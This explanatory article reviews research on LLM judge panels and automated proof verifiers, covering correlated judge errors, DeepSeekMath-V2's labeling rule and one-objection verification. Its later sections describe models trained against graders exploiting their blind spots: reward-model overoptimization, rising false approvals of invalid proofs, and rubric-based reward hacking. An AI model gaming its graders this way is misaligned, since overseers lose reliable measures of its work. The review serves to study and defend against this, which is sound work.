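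To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli calculated the panel's effective number of votes, meaning how many independent voters would carry the same information. The formula comes from survey statistics. Record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose these values have the same variance v for every judge. If the k judges err independently, the average of their values has variance v/k. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is larger:

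variance of the average = (v / k) × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ].

An average over n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ].

Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel's effective number of votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of votes n approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and going from five judges to nine adds only 0.22.

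The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best judge, Qwen3-32B. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and this panel scored about 94%. The figure is more useful as a measure of the accuracy lost to shared errors than as a realistic target. The simulation sorts items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then treats all items in a group with the same correct label as equally hard. Real items within a group differ, and one with a misleading phrase can cause every judge to err at once.

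All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Keeping only unanimous verdicts would therefore lower the error rate from 28% to 9%, but discard two thirds of the items. If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 to be wrong.

### Counting the votes differently

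If some judges are better than others or repeat each other's mistakes, a weighted vote might do better than a plain one. Kohli tried three established methods:

| Method | Needs an answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | no | 72.0% |
| Reliability inferred from how the judges agree (Dawid-Skene) | no | 70.7% |
| Weights based on each judge's accuracy | yes | 72.2% |
| Weights based on the correlations between errors | yes | 72.4% |

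The Dawid-Skene method estimates how reliable each judge is from the votes alone. It works well when judges err independently, because a judge that often disagrees with the rest is then probably wrong. But when several judges make the same mistake, they look reliable because they agree. Weighting by correlation did best here and on a test of choosing the better of two responses, but it lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%.

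Dropping a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges raised it slightly. Asking the judges to reason before they answered raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for two models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

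### Are the items just ambiguous?

One objection is that people also disagree about many of these items. Suppose the first sentence is "A woman is walking her dog" and the second is "A woman is outdoors." Most people would probably say that the first implies the second, but some would point out that she could be in a shopping mall. If 48 people choose one label and 45 choose another, calling the less popular label an error seems harsh.

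This objection has a lot of merit. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and 36 of those came from that third. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. All nine judges were wrong on about 11% of the items in the most disputed third and only 1.5% of those in the least disputed third. A developer who uses a panel on clear-cut questions should therefore see far fewer unanimous errors.

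But ambiguity doesn't explain why the judges' errors are so highly correlated. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. If human disagreement were the main cause, shuffling would have preserved most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On the test of choosing the better of two responses, where the right answers don't depend on a poll, it had 1.99 effective votes.

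Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors the people, because their own labels define the right answer. On every item, no label is more common among the hundred people than the "right" one, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted as an error.

### Three models and a tutoring codebook

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 excerpts from online mathematics lessons in which a student made a mistake. The models had to choose one of five causes for the mistake, such as a slip in carrying out a correct method or a gap in understanding, or say there was too little information to tell.

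Two researchers independently labeled 100 excerpts and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| One model with the final human labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Majority of the three models with the final human labels | 0.57 |
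| One researcher with the other, before discussion | 0.59 |

The majority label was no closer to the human labels than the best single model's labels were. All three models diagnosed gaps in understanding too readily. In one excerpt, a student correctly worked through two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The researchers decided there wasn't enough information, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding.

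The human labels are an unreliable standard, since the researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts. Each model matched the final labels about as well as the researchers had matched each other, so the study doesn't show that a model is worse than one trained person. The models also received the same instructions, including 17 worked examples, which may have made their answers more alike. Still, a developer who saw only the agreement between models would have overestimated the models' agreement with people.

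### How DeepSeek labels proofs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses agreement between graders differently. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Proofs usually have no final answer to vote on, so the team trained a verifier, a grader that lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 means it is fundamentally flawed.

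Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if it described a flaw that wasn't there. To prevent this, the team also trained the model to do what they call meta-verification, which means checking whether the flaws reported in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied the first labels for this task too.

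The team then trained a proof generator with the verifier's score as its main reward. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labeling new proofs by hand took longer. The team replaced this work with an automatic rule:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model runs m second-level checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
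3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The next verifier was trained on the new labels and then supplied the rewards for the next generator.

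The table compares the rule with a simple majority vote for a few made-up cases, with 16 analyses per proof and k set to 1:

| Scores from the 16 analyses | DeepSeek's rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All give 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 give 1, three give 0, no flaw confirmed | 1 | 1 |
| 13 give 1, three give 0, one flaw confirmed | 0 | 1 |
| 12 give 1, three give 0.5 with flaws confirmed, one gives 0 with no flaw confirmed | no label | 1 |

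In the third case, one confirmed objection outweighs 13 approvals. In the last case, no confirmed flaw supports the lowest score, but other analyses did find real problems, so the proof gets no automatic label.

### One objection against many approvals

A grader that approves a proof may have missed a flaw, but one that objects points to a particular step, which someone can then check. Checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it.

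Suppose a proof contains a subtle flaw that each analysis finds with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses finds it is

1 − 0.8^16 = 0.97.

A majority vote would reject the same proof less than 0.2% of the time, because at least nine of the 16 analyses would have to find the flaw. By Condorcet's result, more analyses would make the majority even more likely to approve the proof, because most miss the flaw.

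Acting on a single objection also multiplies false alarms. If each analysis wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, at least one of 16 will do so for 56% of sound proofs. The second-level checks reduce these false alarms. If they confirm 10% of false objections and 90% of real ones, the rule with k set to 1 wrongly marks down about 8% of sound proofs and still catches the subtle flaw 96% of the time. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but in practice they may be less so, since an unusual but valid step could trigger the same objection repeatedly.

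If the verifier can't detect a flaw at all, running more analyses won't find it. Suppose a fifth of flawed proofs contain only flaws of this kind, and each analysis has a 0.2 probability of finding the flaw in each of the other flawed proofs. Sixteen analyses then catch 78% of the flawed proofs, and 64 catch 80%. The remaining fifth get a label of 1 however many analyses are run, so the next verifier is trained to approve them.

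### The evidence for DeepSeek's labels

The paper's only direct evidence that these labels are accurate is one sentence, which reports that quality checks found them well aligned with expert judgments. It doesn't give the number of proofs the experts checked or how often they agreed with the labels. It also doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, which would affect training differently. The description of the rule leaves out the values of n, m and k and the share of proofs that the team discarded. That share matters because a rule can look accurate if it discards most of the difficult cases.

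Some of the other results rely on the system's own judgments. For example, training with second-level checks raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the model that does those checks also assigned the scores. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems written for the study, but DeepSeek's verifier did the grading, which gives an advantage to a generator trained to satisfy it.

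The contest results are better evidence, because mathematicians judged the final proofs. For each problem, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of the model's checks. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real flaws in its unsuccessful proofs.

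These results would be hard to explain if the automatic labels had been mostly wrong. But the results cover only 24 problems and come from the finished system after an extensive search, so we can't infer from them how many of the training labels were wrong.

### Rejecting a proof on one objection

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later tested the one-objection rule on proofs that people had already graded. They had a model check each proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported a flaw. On 300 proofs of olympiad-level problems, adding more checks steadily improved the results under this rule but made almost no difference under a majority vote.

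The best version also had the model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it found an error. By reading more closely, the model may find flaws that it would miss however many times it read the whole proof.

For GPT-5-mini, this method reduced the share of sound proofs accepted from 92.3% to 85.7%, but raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%. If a developer started with equal numbers of sound and flawed proofs, the share of kept proofs that were flawed would fall from 26% to 16%.

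Huang's team then read some of the supposedly sound proofs that the method had rejected:

| Grader | Serious error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the stronger models' objections pointed to real errors that the human graders had missed. The smaller Qwen model mostly raised baseless objections. Developers who use a weak grader therefore need something like DeepSeek's second-level checks, or they will discard sound proofs. The strict rule also still lets some flawed proofs through. Huang and colleagues note that most of these passed because the checks had failed to detect the flaw.

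A strict threshold also beat a simple majority in a test with a more reliable answer key. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but running it can be slow. One of the models was right 85.1% of the time with a single prediction. Accepting a proof when at least three of five predictions were favorable raised this by only 0.3 points, while requiring four raised it to 87.4%.

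### When a model trains against its graders

These tests measure graders on a fixed set of proofs, but training changes the proofs a model writes by making the kinds that graders approve more common. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 proofs are sound, 50 have flaws that the graders detect and 10 have flaws that they never detect. If training removes the 50 rejected proofs and leaves the others in the same proportion, proofs with undetected flaws rise from 10% of the total to 20%, while the graders find no errors at all.

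Researchers studied a version of this problem in 2023 with reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's responses. A language model trained to get high scores can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and developers hoped to prevent this by averaging several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results. Two months later, a Google team reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023).

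The Google team averaged the scores of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. When the team used only one reward model to pick, a larger reward model scored the chosen summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that shared their original training and differed only in the final stage, and to 90% with five that the team had trained separately from the start.

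Even the most varied group of reward models had shared weaknesses. When the team trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the human preference data. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses with these features, so averaging the scores couldn't prevent the changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model towards responses unlike any in the reward models' training data, where the reward models can all make the same errors.

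An experiment by Milikic and colleagues shows how this can happen over a training run. They trained a prover using Lean's verdict for the roughly 43% of proofs where it arrived in time, and predictions from two models for the rest. These remaining proofs passed only if both models accepted them. The pair accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs after 25 steps and 28.9% after 250. In runs with a single, weaker grader, the figure reached 74.1% for one grader and 99.6% for another.

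The prover trained with the pair still did almost as well as one trained on Lean's verdicts alone. It proved 62.2% of test problems on the first attempt, and the Lean-only prover proved 62.4%. Agreement between the two graders slowed the rise in false approvals, and the exact verdicts for the remaining proofs may have limited the effect of those approvals on training. Developers who label proofs written in ordinary language don't have such exact verdicts.

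A fixed grader can also accept a larger share of wrong answers as the model it grades improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used one grader to check answers to grade-school mathematics problems from Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more convincing. Some may also be correct answers that the answer key wrongly counts as mistakes, and a good grader would be right to accept these.

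The same researchers tried to improve a model by training it on corrected versions of the answers that the grader had rejected. Wrong answers that the grader accepted never entered the training data. The training made the model worse. The true error rate of the system's answers varied between 14% and 32% from round to round, while the error rate estimated by the grader stayed near 3%. They ran this experiment only once, but the gap between the true and estimated rates is too large to be due to chance.

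DeepSeek tries to avoid this problem by retraining the verifier on the generator's new proofs. But each new generator starts from the verifier's weights, and later verifiers start from a model that combines both skills, so the two are likely to miss some of the same flaws. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level theorems, reports that in early tests a model often missed subtle flaws when it checked its own proofs in a separate session. The developers switched to a more independent check.

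A better grader reduces false credit, though it may make some of the same errors as a weaker one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a grader that checked each response against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the grader's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

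The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but it made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both graders gave full credit to responses that met only part of a requirement. The true error rates are probably higher, because Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as mistaken only if all three panel members rejected it, which leaves out any mistake that even one member shared.
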